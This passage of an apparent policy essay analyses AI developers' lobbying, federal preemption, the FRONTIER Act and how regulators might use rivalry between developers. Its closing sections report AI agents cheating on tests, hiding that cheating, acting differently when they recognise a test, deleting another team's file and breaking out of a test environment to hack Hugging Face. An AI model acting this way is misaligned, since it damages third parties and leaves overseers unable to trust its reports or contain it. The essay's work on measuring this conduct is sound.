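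Anthropic was also poorly placed in 2025 to burden its largest competitors. Amodei put its revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion that October, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. A $20 million compliance cost would have been 0.3% of that, a larger share than for Google or Meta, each of which took in well over $100 billion a year. But by August 2026 Anthropic's annual rate had reached $65 billion (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), so the same cost would be about 0.03%. A company's reasons for supporting a rule can change as it grows, even if its arguments stay the same.

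Many who joined the dispute had a financial interest in it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, sided with Sacks. In September 2026, Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir, warned that rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*). As an Anthropic investor, he might profit from that outcome, which makes his warning more believable than one from a competitor. But he also invests in other technology companies that the rules could affect.

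Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. In the exchange that followed, Sacks argued that an agency that approved AI models would create long queues, which would hurt small developers more than the cost of paperwork. A startup with enough money for 12 months would use up half of it in a six-month wait, while a large company could live on revenue from its existing products. An exemption for less capable models would spare most startups the queue, but not one that was trying to build AGI.

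### Developers that give their models away

A revenue threshold doesn't protect a large company whose business model makes a rule unusually expensive to follow. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Others, including Anthropic, keep these numbers private and sell access through their own servers. They can monitor customers and withdraw a dangerous model, whereas open-weight developers can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

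Meta was the largest developer to make this complaint about SB 1047. Its revenue was far larger than Anthropic's, so it could easily have paid for audits. It objected to being liable for what others did with its free Llama models. The amended bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, and removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million.

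Other opponents of the bill made similar arguments. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would stifle open-source development, and that some critics feared it would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supported the aim of making developers more accountable, but pointed out that public bodies, charities and research groups also train large models, and that these models help outsiders understand the technology.

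These arguments show that the bill would have burdened some developers more than others, but not that the difference was unfair. If open-weight models are harder to control, a rule aimed at misuse should burden their developers more. A rule that ignored that would favour those developers by leaving the public to bear the risk. Officials need to know how much more dangerous an open-weight model is than a comparable closed one, and developers on both sides have reasons to give a biased answer.

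The philosopher Thomas Metcalf's article "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) helps explain why officials might get this wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites it for three features that make AI prone to capture: rapid innovation, the industry's superior information, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. These features don't determine which developers will benefit, but together they could let a group of closed developers persuade officials that open models are too dangerous, or let open-weight developers persuade them of the opposite, before anyone else has enough evidence to object.

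The dispute has since extended to Chinese models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sacks argued that labelling these models as products of intellectual property theft would hurt American companies that build on them. He named the coding startup Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A restriction on these models fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than SB 53 does, because it would take a free input away from smaller competitors and cost a closed developer almost nothing. It could still be justified if the theft, which Sacks called unproven, happened.

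### Telling self-serving support from sincere support

Officials can't know a company's motives for backing a rule, but they can examine how the rule would affect the company. One test is whether the rule binds its backer. SB 53 applies to Anthropic, but Amodei told KQED that the transparency it required was something the company "already does". The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, and might have required more from a competitor with weaker practices. It may also cover less of Anthropic's work than it seemed to in 2025, because the company says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 below the law's computing threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this, but it shows why officials should ask both whether a rule covers its backer and what the backer would have to change.

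A second test is whether the backer would accept a stricter version. Anthropic's record is mixed. In June 2024, Amodei thought SB 1047 was premature and that the industry should first agree on a "responsible scaling policy", Anthropic's name for its own safety policy. Even after the August amendments, the company found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). These objections count against the idea that Anthropic wanted the heaviest possible burden on competitors. They are consistent with a company protecting its own freedom or one that honestly thought the bill was badly designed.

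Anthropic did better on this test in 2026, when it supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which would give outsiders access to its own most capable models. A backer's most informative offer is a version of the rules that is stricter where they would burden it most. A closed developer might offer independent evaluators access to its unreleased models, and an open-weight developer might offer to delay publication while others test the model.

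It also helps to ask who is exempt, because an exemption that covers only the backer is a bad sign. SB 53's threshold instead spares smaller competitors and leaves Anthropic covered. Amodei's latest proposals would apply to all frontier AI companies, including his own, although Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. But exempting smaller companies can be good politics as well as good policy, because it gives startups less reason to oppose the bill. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

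All three tests can miss a rule that helps every developer at the public's expense. For example, OpenAI backed the Illinois bill with a liability shield, which would have protected its competitors too.

### Why motive does not settle whether a rule is good

Salop and Scheffman treat the dominant firm's profit, the injury to its rivals and the loss to consumers as separate conditions, so a rule can profit the firm and injure its rivals without harming consumers. They acknowledge that consumers may gain, even at higher prices, if the strategy makes them value the product more, as a credible safety standard might. Their model also leaves out people who never buy the product, and preventing harm to those people is a large part of the case for AI safety laws.

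Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where losing one developer could matter much more than losing one restaurant. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 international AI summit in Britain, also argued that a safety rule isn't necessarily capture and noted that even some challengers were asking governments to intervene.

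A sincere developer could also back a bad rule, for example by persuading a state to require a testing method that it believes in but that doesn't work. Motive is more useful for deciding how far to trust claims that officials can't check. If a company would gain from a licensing system, its prediction that licences will prevent a catastrophe deserves less weight, and so does a competitor's prediction of economic ruin if that competitor would lose from the system. Once officials can test whether a safeguard works, neither company's motive matters much.

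An AGI regulator would have a particular reason to care about a rule's effect on competitors, even when it was sure that the rule made AI safer. If the rule drove a developer out of the market, the regulator would lose a company that knew enough to contradict the remaining developers and sometimes had an incentive to do so.

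## What competing developers want in common from federal law

Developers have reason to disagree about a rule that burdens one of them more than another. They have much less reason to disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, because every large developer has to obey the state laws that would be removed. Preemption is therefore a good test of whether rivalry still helps the public when the rivals want the same thing.

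### What each developer gains from preemption

Suppose five states each require their own safety report and audit, costing each developer $4 million a year per state, and a single federal requirement would cost $6 million a year. Replacing the state rules with the federal one would save every developer $14 million a year, including any that did nothing to help pass it. Federal preemption would therefore be a collective good in Olson's sense, but the saving is too small to matter much to companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

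Federal preemption would probably benefit developers far more by blocking future state laws than by blocking existing ones. Illinois went further than California and New York, and the Massachusetts Senate voted to go further still. If a state someday required approval before release, it could delay a product worth billions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the loss of future state laws worse for the public than the loss of existing ones, because states are likely to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026 as AI's risks become harder to deny.

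Developers differ more over what Congress should enact in exchange. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to a commentary with the same title (Khan, 2026). OpenAI recommends what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws, Congress adopts what they have in common, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same frontier risks.

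OpenAI would also go beyond the state laws. The federal testing center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and assessors certified by the center would periodically review the largest developers. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if a lack of staff or equipment made it miss its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. At the center's present budget of $10 million a year, that could happen often. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, less than two months after OpenAI defended the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability.

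Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets a harder condition, opposing preemption of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposed framework. That framework would let the government block or deter dangerous releases and would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it might cover the many Claude models that Anthropic says it trained below California's line. On coverage, then, Anthropic proposed a rule that was stricter than California's and would burden Anthropic itself.

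The same federal law could also burden some developers more than others. Bullock describes the safety framework that xAI published under California's law as "barebones" and says the state has no realistic way to demand more. If a federal agency set minimum standards for these documents, xAI would have to do more work than competitors that already publish detailed ones. All of these developers would gain from preemption of state laws, but one with weak practices would gain most if the federal law set few standards, while one with strong practices could accept more.

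### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Trahan had already faced significant criticism for that provision, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. In 2025 he supported a moratorium that Bullock said would have replaced most state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

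This time the sponsors offered a lot in return. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework and hire evaluators licensed by the federal testing center. The evaluators would have judged whether the framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and authorized $100 million a year for the center, ten times its current budget.

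Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because its preemption clause was much too broad. The clause covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. Bullock cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, the clause might preempt a state rule about chatbots if a developer could obey it only by retraining its model. The draft could have preempted some child safety laws this way, and it had nothing to replace them.

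Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The new bill would override state requirements on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This would displace the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but not laws that protect children or rules for businesses that merely use AI. The official summary doesn't mention an expiry date.

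A developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act increase with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public safety framework; an annual audit of whether the company follows it |
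| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security write the detailed rules and license the evaluators. It would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Evaluators would have to send their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not privately negotiate a submitted report before the government saw it.

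Evaluators would consider a model's safeguards acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, could pass if its developer expects $2 billion in benefits. The developer would know more than anyone about those benefits and would have a reason to exaggerate them. Competitors could dispute the estimate, but they will all want generous estimates for their own models.

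The bill would also give the secretary of commerce emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that only its developer was using, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

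Some other changes would suit developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections while keeping a confidential channel for employees to report incidents. Employees could therefore lose their jobs after reporting a danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, a problem if developers keep getting better results from less computing. The bill's summary also lists nothing comparable to the $100 million a year in the June draft. None of this shows that developers asked for the changes, since sponsors often drop provisions to make a bill easier to pass.

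OpenAI had encouraged the sponsors before they introduced the bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called their work "a productive step forward". He also welcomed the work of Senate and House leaders on national safety proposals, and said OpenAI had held constructive conversations with many of them. OpenAI didn't have to back one effort over the others, because any of them could produce the single national regime it wanted. Its praise doesn't show that it supports emergency powers, since the summary of the June draft contains no power to suspend a model.

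Lehane said that until Congress acts, states should stay close to what California, New York and Illinois had agreed on. He warned of "policy creep" and opposed having states carry out highly technical reviews. Nine days later, the Massachusetts Senate voted for such reviews.

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with parts also referred to the Science Committee. Congress has passed none of the proposals. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

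### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had publicly asked for a federal law strong enough to justify preemption. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Its fiercest critics were safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
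|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a dangerous model | No new power; the federal center could only recommend safeguards | Commerce, through an order that the developer could then challenge | A federal court, if Commerce proved its case |
| Who would vouch for evaluators | The federal center | Commerce, for those assessing very large developers | The evaluators themselves |
| State laws it would override | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar laws, plus state attempts to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

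Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concentrated on these three subjects. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluators, but it set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Bullock said on X that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's own public framework had proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping". The draft let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act also allows this for its annual audits, so the bigger difference is that under the draft nobody would check whether an evaluator was any good.

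To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc reports that the department could act only on risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escaped its developer's control, and only if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury or the damage could exceed $1 billion. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

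The weak rules for evaluators would have made this court process worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator might find no danger, leaving Commerce with little evidence to take to court. The developer would have all of its own records and staff, and the judge would not have to give extra weight to the government's experts.

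The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. Hashim added that the draft never allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Because the draft also overrode state laws, only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

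Anthropic had a reason to fear quick government orders. On June 12, the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought the government had used powers designed for other purposes and given Anthropic no due process. A company that has been through this can reasonably want a judge involved, and even the FRONTIER Act limits which officials can suspend a model. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with covering the dangers of models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

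Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within three days. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. He also said that some members of Congress won't support a safety law that leaves states free to add their own rules. If he is right, any federal law may have to include some preemption, whatever developers want.

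Cimino was less willing to compromise on blocking. He agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that the power was never used, but thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse. He compared the process to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the company. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, since a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He believed the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

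Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The FRONTIER Act, the main alternative to Anthropic's draft, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so this criticism applies equally to both.

The critics' case is strongest where the draft's provisions had little to do with abuse of power. A developer that fears arbitrary orders needs a prompt hearing before a neutral judge, but that fear doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why a court should have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

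### When the usual dissenter agrees with its rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic proposed similar limits on the federal government's power to stop a model. OpenAI's blueprint gave the federal center no power to block one. Anthropic's draft went further by giving the government the power to do so, but that power would have been hard to use. Both companies had a reason to make it difficult for officials to stop a model quickly, because the next model officials want to stop could belong to either of them.

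Legislators had come to rely on Anthropic to tell them when a rule was too weak. On this subject, its interests were much closer to those of its competitors, and no other developer was likely to take its place. The critics Hashim and Stanciuc quote are commentators and people from outside groups such as LawAI, Encode and AVERI, which works on AI auditing; none speaks for a rival developer. Milgrom and Roberts' theory predicts this lack of criticism from rivals when every informed party has the same interest.

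A developer trusted for dissenting from its industry can make a weak rule easier to pass. Congressional staff would probably have treated the same draft from a trade association as the industry's opening bid. Because it came from the developer best known for demanding tough rules, it could look like the most any reasonable person would ask for. Mowshowitz worried about this when he called it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered the draft as a template.

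Anthropic's federal draft was also hard to reconcile with its position in Massachusetts. The company had praised that state's plan for outside evaluations every 120 days, but the draft would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, probably including the Massachusetts plan. Cimino's promised revision might remove the conflict. The FRONTIER Act would probably override the plan too, and it requires evaluators' reports only every six months.

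Anthropic has supported state laws less consistently than it sometimes suggests. In an essay arguing for binding federal rules, Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped pass. But the company had criticised the bill before the governor negotiated a milder version.

The public learned of the federal draft because someone gave it to a journalist. Cimino said only that a version "was shared with the press". The source could have been a congressional office or anyone else with a copy, and there is no public evidence that a competitor leaked it.

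Dario Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, in a letter on his website. Terry reports that he outlined five kinds of safety regulation for Congress to adopt and said Anthropic had already adopted some of them voluntarily. Voluntary adoption makes it harder for other developers to claim that a rule is impossible to follow. But the objections to the October draft were about who certifies an evaluator and what a judge must consider, and a list of principles can't settle them. The wording of the revised bill will show more clearly what Anthropic is prepared to accept.

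### Becker's competing pressure groups

Developers can also spend money to oppose one another. The economist Gary Becker's 1983 article *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* explains why this might limit what any of them can get. In Becker's basic model, one group receives a subsidy and another pays the tax that funds it. Both spend money and effort to create political pressure, and when one group gains influence, the other loses the same amount. Each group keeps spending until another dollar spent on pressure would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

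The groups don't start out equal. A group's influence depends on how well it turns its resources into pressure compared with the other group, and controlling free riding gives it an advantage. Becker agreed with Olson and Stigler on this, but he was more optimistic about the result because taxes and subsidies usually waste something. Suppose a policy transfers $100 million but costs the losers $120 million and benefits the winners by only $90 million. The losers then have more at stake than the winners. As the waste grows, the losers have more reason to fight and the winners have less, so the most wasteful policies should be the hardest to keep.

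This suggests that an AI rule that saved developers a little but endangered the public a lot would meet strong resistance. But Becker's argument depends on the losers being able to organise, and Olson doubted that large groups could. Many of the people at risk don't yet know about the danger, and some are too young to vote. A rich company could make up for this weakness, at least on the questions where it sided with the public.

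A simple contest with invented numbers shows what opposed spending can do. Suppose the strictness of a law on a scale from 0 to 10 is

10 × safety spending ÷ total spending.

If the safety side spends $20 million and its opponents spend $80 million, the law scores 2. If both sides double their spending, the law still scores 2, so the extra $100 million changes nothing. If only the safety side raises its spending, to $80 million, the score rises to 5. Opposed spending can therefore matter a great deal even when much of it cancels out. Becker recognised that both sides would also be better off if they could agree to spend less.

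### Two networks of AI money

The 2026 elections included something close to this contest. Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund, opposed Public First Action, an Anthropic-funded group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This partly fits Becker's account, since one side spent heavily and the other then organised its own spending. But the pause in donations to Leading the Future in the third quarter of 2026 is hard to interpret. The committee's backers may have thought more money wouldn't help, or that it already had enough.

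Election results would be hard to interpret too. A committee that backs likely winners will have an impressive record whether or not its money made a difference. Candidates also win or lose because of housing costs, immigration or their opponents' mistakes. It would be better to look at close races in which one side unexpectedly spent much more than the other, and then at how the winners voted on AI.

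The two networks also do not simply represent two companies. Brockman's donations do not set out OpenAI's policy, which included support for annual audits in Illinois. A legislator might reasonably wonder whether the company's endorsements or its cofounder's donations better reflect its position. It is also unclear whether the candidates Anthropic helps elect would support stricter rules than the ones it has proposed.

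Spending by rival groups can cancel out only where the groups disagree. Leading the Future and Public First Action disagree about how much AI regulation the country needs. But if a bill let Commerce suspend models without first going to court, Anthropic and OpenAI might both want to weaken that power. In the contest above, the $20 million would then go to the other side, and the score would fall from 2 to 0 unless somebody else paid to defend the power.

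Even when the money cancels out, it can make legislators more dependent on the industry. Suppose one network spends $3 million on advertisements against a candidate, and the other spends the same amount on advertisements in support. Voters may end up with much the same views they would have had anyway. But the candidate has learned that offending one group of AI donors can bring millions of dollars in attack advertisements, and that another group can pay for the defence. Once in office, the candidate has a reason to avoid a bill that both groups would dislike.

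If Leading the Future were the only network, a credible threat to spend $3 million on attack advertisements might stop legislators from supporting any AI safety law. A rival network makes it safer to vote for rules that at least one developer accepts, which helps when developers disagree as sharply as they did over Massachusetts. It doesn't make it safer to support a rule that no developer wants. To support such a rule safely, legislators would need money from people with no stake in an AI company, or voters who cared enough about the issue to make the money matter less.

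Lobbying is harder to judge than campaign spending because the public usually can't tell which position the money supports. Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills or issues they discussed, but they don't have to say what they asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI could both report lobbying on the FRONTIER Act whether they wanted the same change or opposite ones. Their combined spending would show how much pressure Congress was under, but applying Becker's model also requires knowing which way each company was pushing. The leaked draft gave the public that information for one company and one bill.

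## How a regulator could use the rivalry

An AGI regulator can learn from developers' disagreements, and it can also influence how often they disagree, because its rules affect what a company gains by speaking up. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses how regulators get information from industry as a game with incentives like these. Anything one firm reveals can help a regulator write stricter rules for all of them, so the industry has a common interest in silence. But keeping silent is a collective-action problem, because any one firm can break the silence.

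### What makes a company break the silence

In their example, two firms each get a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. If only one reveals what it knows, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets nothing. If both reveal, each gets 6. The firms stay silent as long as they trust each other, since neither can do better than 10.

Now suppose firm B would get 11 from revealing alone, perhaps because it has already found a safer way to make the product. B is then better off revealing, whether or not firm A does. A expects this and reveals too, because it would otherwise get nothing. If B's payoff from revealing alone had been 9, the regulator could have produced the same result by giving B favourable treatment worth 2.

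Something similar happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. A ban would cost the company less than its competitors, since few of its aerosols still contained CFCs. It had come up with a water-based alternative two decades before.

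Companies that break with their industry risk retaliation. A former executive at a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the firm cooperated with regulators, people in the industry made personal attacks and competitors sometimes tried to delay its new construction. AI developers could retaliate too, since some invest in one another or sell one another computing power.

Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look first for the firm with the least to lose from talking, and to use rewards and penalties if no firm comes forward. They even argue that what might look like capture by one firm can serve the public if the firm gives up information that leads to better rules. But the favoured firm may supply only the evidence that hurts its competitors, so the regulator also needs ways to check what it hears.

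### Separate filings on the same questions

A regulator could require every developer to answer the same questions by the same date, with test records attached and without seeing the others' answers. Suppose four developers report that their models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a fifth doesn't mention the subject. Even a regulator that had never heard of the problem would then know that it exists and which company to ask about it. Milgrom and Roberts' sceptical regulator has to know in advance which facts matter, but comparable filings reduce that need.

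The regulator would have to specify the tests in detail, or it might get results it couldn't compare, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures. Coglianese and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when sources use different units that a regulator can't convert.

A duty to report isn't enough, because a regulator can easily notice when a company sends nothing but will find it very hard to prove that a company that sent 50 studies should have sent 60. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, and courts could fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Yet when the agency later waived penalties for five years for companies that came forward, they produced 11,000 studies they had not previously disclosed.

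False or selective filings can be deadly. The drug company Eli Lilly didn't tell American regulators about deaths overseas when it applied to sell Oraflex. The drug had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it.

Penalties have to be large compared with what a company gains by hiding something. If a false record would save a developer from a delay worth $50 million, and the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $250 million to make the false record unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the state caught every false record. A regulator could also make executives personally certify filings, as Congress did for company accounts in 2002. It should penalise missing tests as well as missing records, or a developer could avoid recording bad results by not running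 the tests.

A regulator can also learn from what companies tell other audiences. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration spent weeks testing cigarettes for added nicotine and learned nothing useful. It learned much more from the tobacco companies' patent applications, in which the companies boasted of new ways to control nicotine levels. An AGI regulator could compare a developer's safety filings with its presentations to investors and look for contradictions, such as promising investors an AI system that can run a laboratory alone while telling the regulator that the system needs constant human help.

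Comparing filings won't reveal anything that all the developers leave out, whether they agreed to omit it or none of them thought of it.

### Confidential comments from competitors

Before a release, a regulator might ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The regulator could then invite other developers, some of which might want the release delayed, to criticise it in confidence. Regulators have told Coglianese and colleagues that they sometimes bring opposed parties together informally to test competing claims.

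The closest precedent in AI is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. A regulator could make such tests routine and schedule them early enough for the findings to affect the decision to release a model.

The obvious risk is sabotage. If a month's delay would cost the applicant $50 million in sales and send some of its customers to a competitor, that competitor has a reason to object even if nothing is wrong. The regulator could require every objection to include a test that its own staff can repeat, and let the review continue on schedule unless the test confirms the problem. It could also keep a record of each company's objections and pay less attention to developers whose past warnings were repeatedly baseless.

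Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a good safety case may reveal how a developer trained its model. Competitors could instead test the model on the regulator's computers without seeing the safety case. They would probably find fewer problems this way, since they couldn't see which tests the developer had skipped. Alternatively, the regulator's staff could read the full safety case and ask competitors general questions about its methods.

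Confidentiality also protects the critic from retaliation, but less well in a small industry. If there are only five developers, an applicant can narrow the critic down to four rivals, and the technical content of the objection may reveal who wrote it. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that regulators confirm a tip through another source before using it. An AGI regulator could rerun the critic's test and present the result as its own finding.

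Some competitors may have little reason to criticise an applicant. Google, for instance, has invested in Anthropic, so it could lose money if the regulator delayed an Anthropic model. Commenters should therefore have to disclose any stake they hold in the applicant. Developers are also unlikely to volunteer criticisms that apply equally to their own models.

### Comparing developers with one another

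In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a way to regulate local monopolies without knowing their true costs. The regulator pays each firm according to the average cost of similar firms elsewhere. A firm can't raise its price by being wasteful, and it keeps whatever it saves by being efficient. Shleifer compared this to the way Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case.

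For AI safety, a regulator could compare developers' results on the same tests instead of their costs. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such results. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

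OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google can hardly claim that a much lower rate is impossible, because its own Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A regulator that didn't know what rate was achievable could learn a good deal from these figures.

The regulator would still have to choose a standard. The table covers one model from each of four developers and compares each model's cheating rate with two possible limits based on the other three.

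| Developer and model | Cheating rate | Average of the other three | Median of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Neon would pass easily if the limit were the average, mainly because Grok's poor result raises the average, but it would fail if the limit were the median. The median is a better choice in a small industry because one very careless developer can't loosen the standard for everyone else.

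Both limits fail if all the models share a flaw. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With rates this close, a developer whose model cheats in one run out of ten could look respectable beside its competitors. A regulator therefore needs a fixed limit too, based on how much harm a failure could do.

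The institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods make a large difference. This supports comparing developers, because they control how they train their models. But the institute also found that models often didn't disclose their cheating, either when asked or in their written reasoning. A low measured rate could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats or that much of its cheating goes undetected.

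Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Five months later, OpenAI had the best score on Gray Swan's benchmark. A regulator should investigate an incident like this regardless of the developer's average score.

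Developers could also train their models to do well on a known test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, and a regulator would have to keep its own items private and replace them regularly. If the standard depended only on competitors' results, developers could agree not to improve.

### Leniency for the first developer to report

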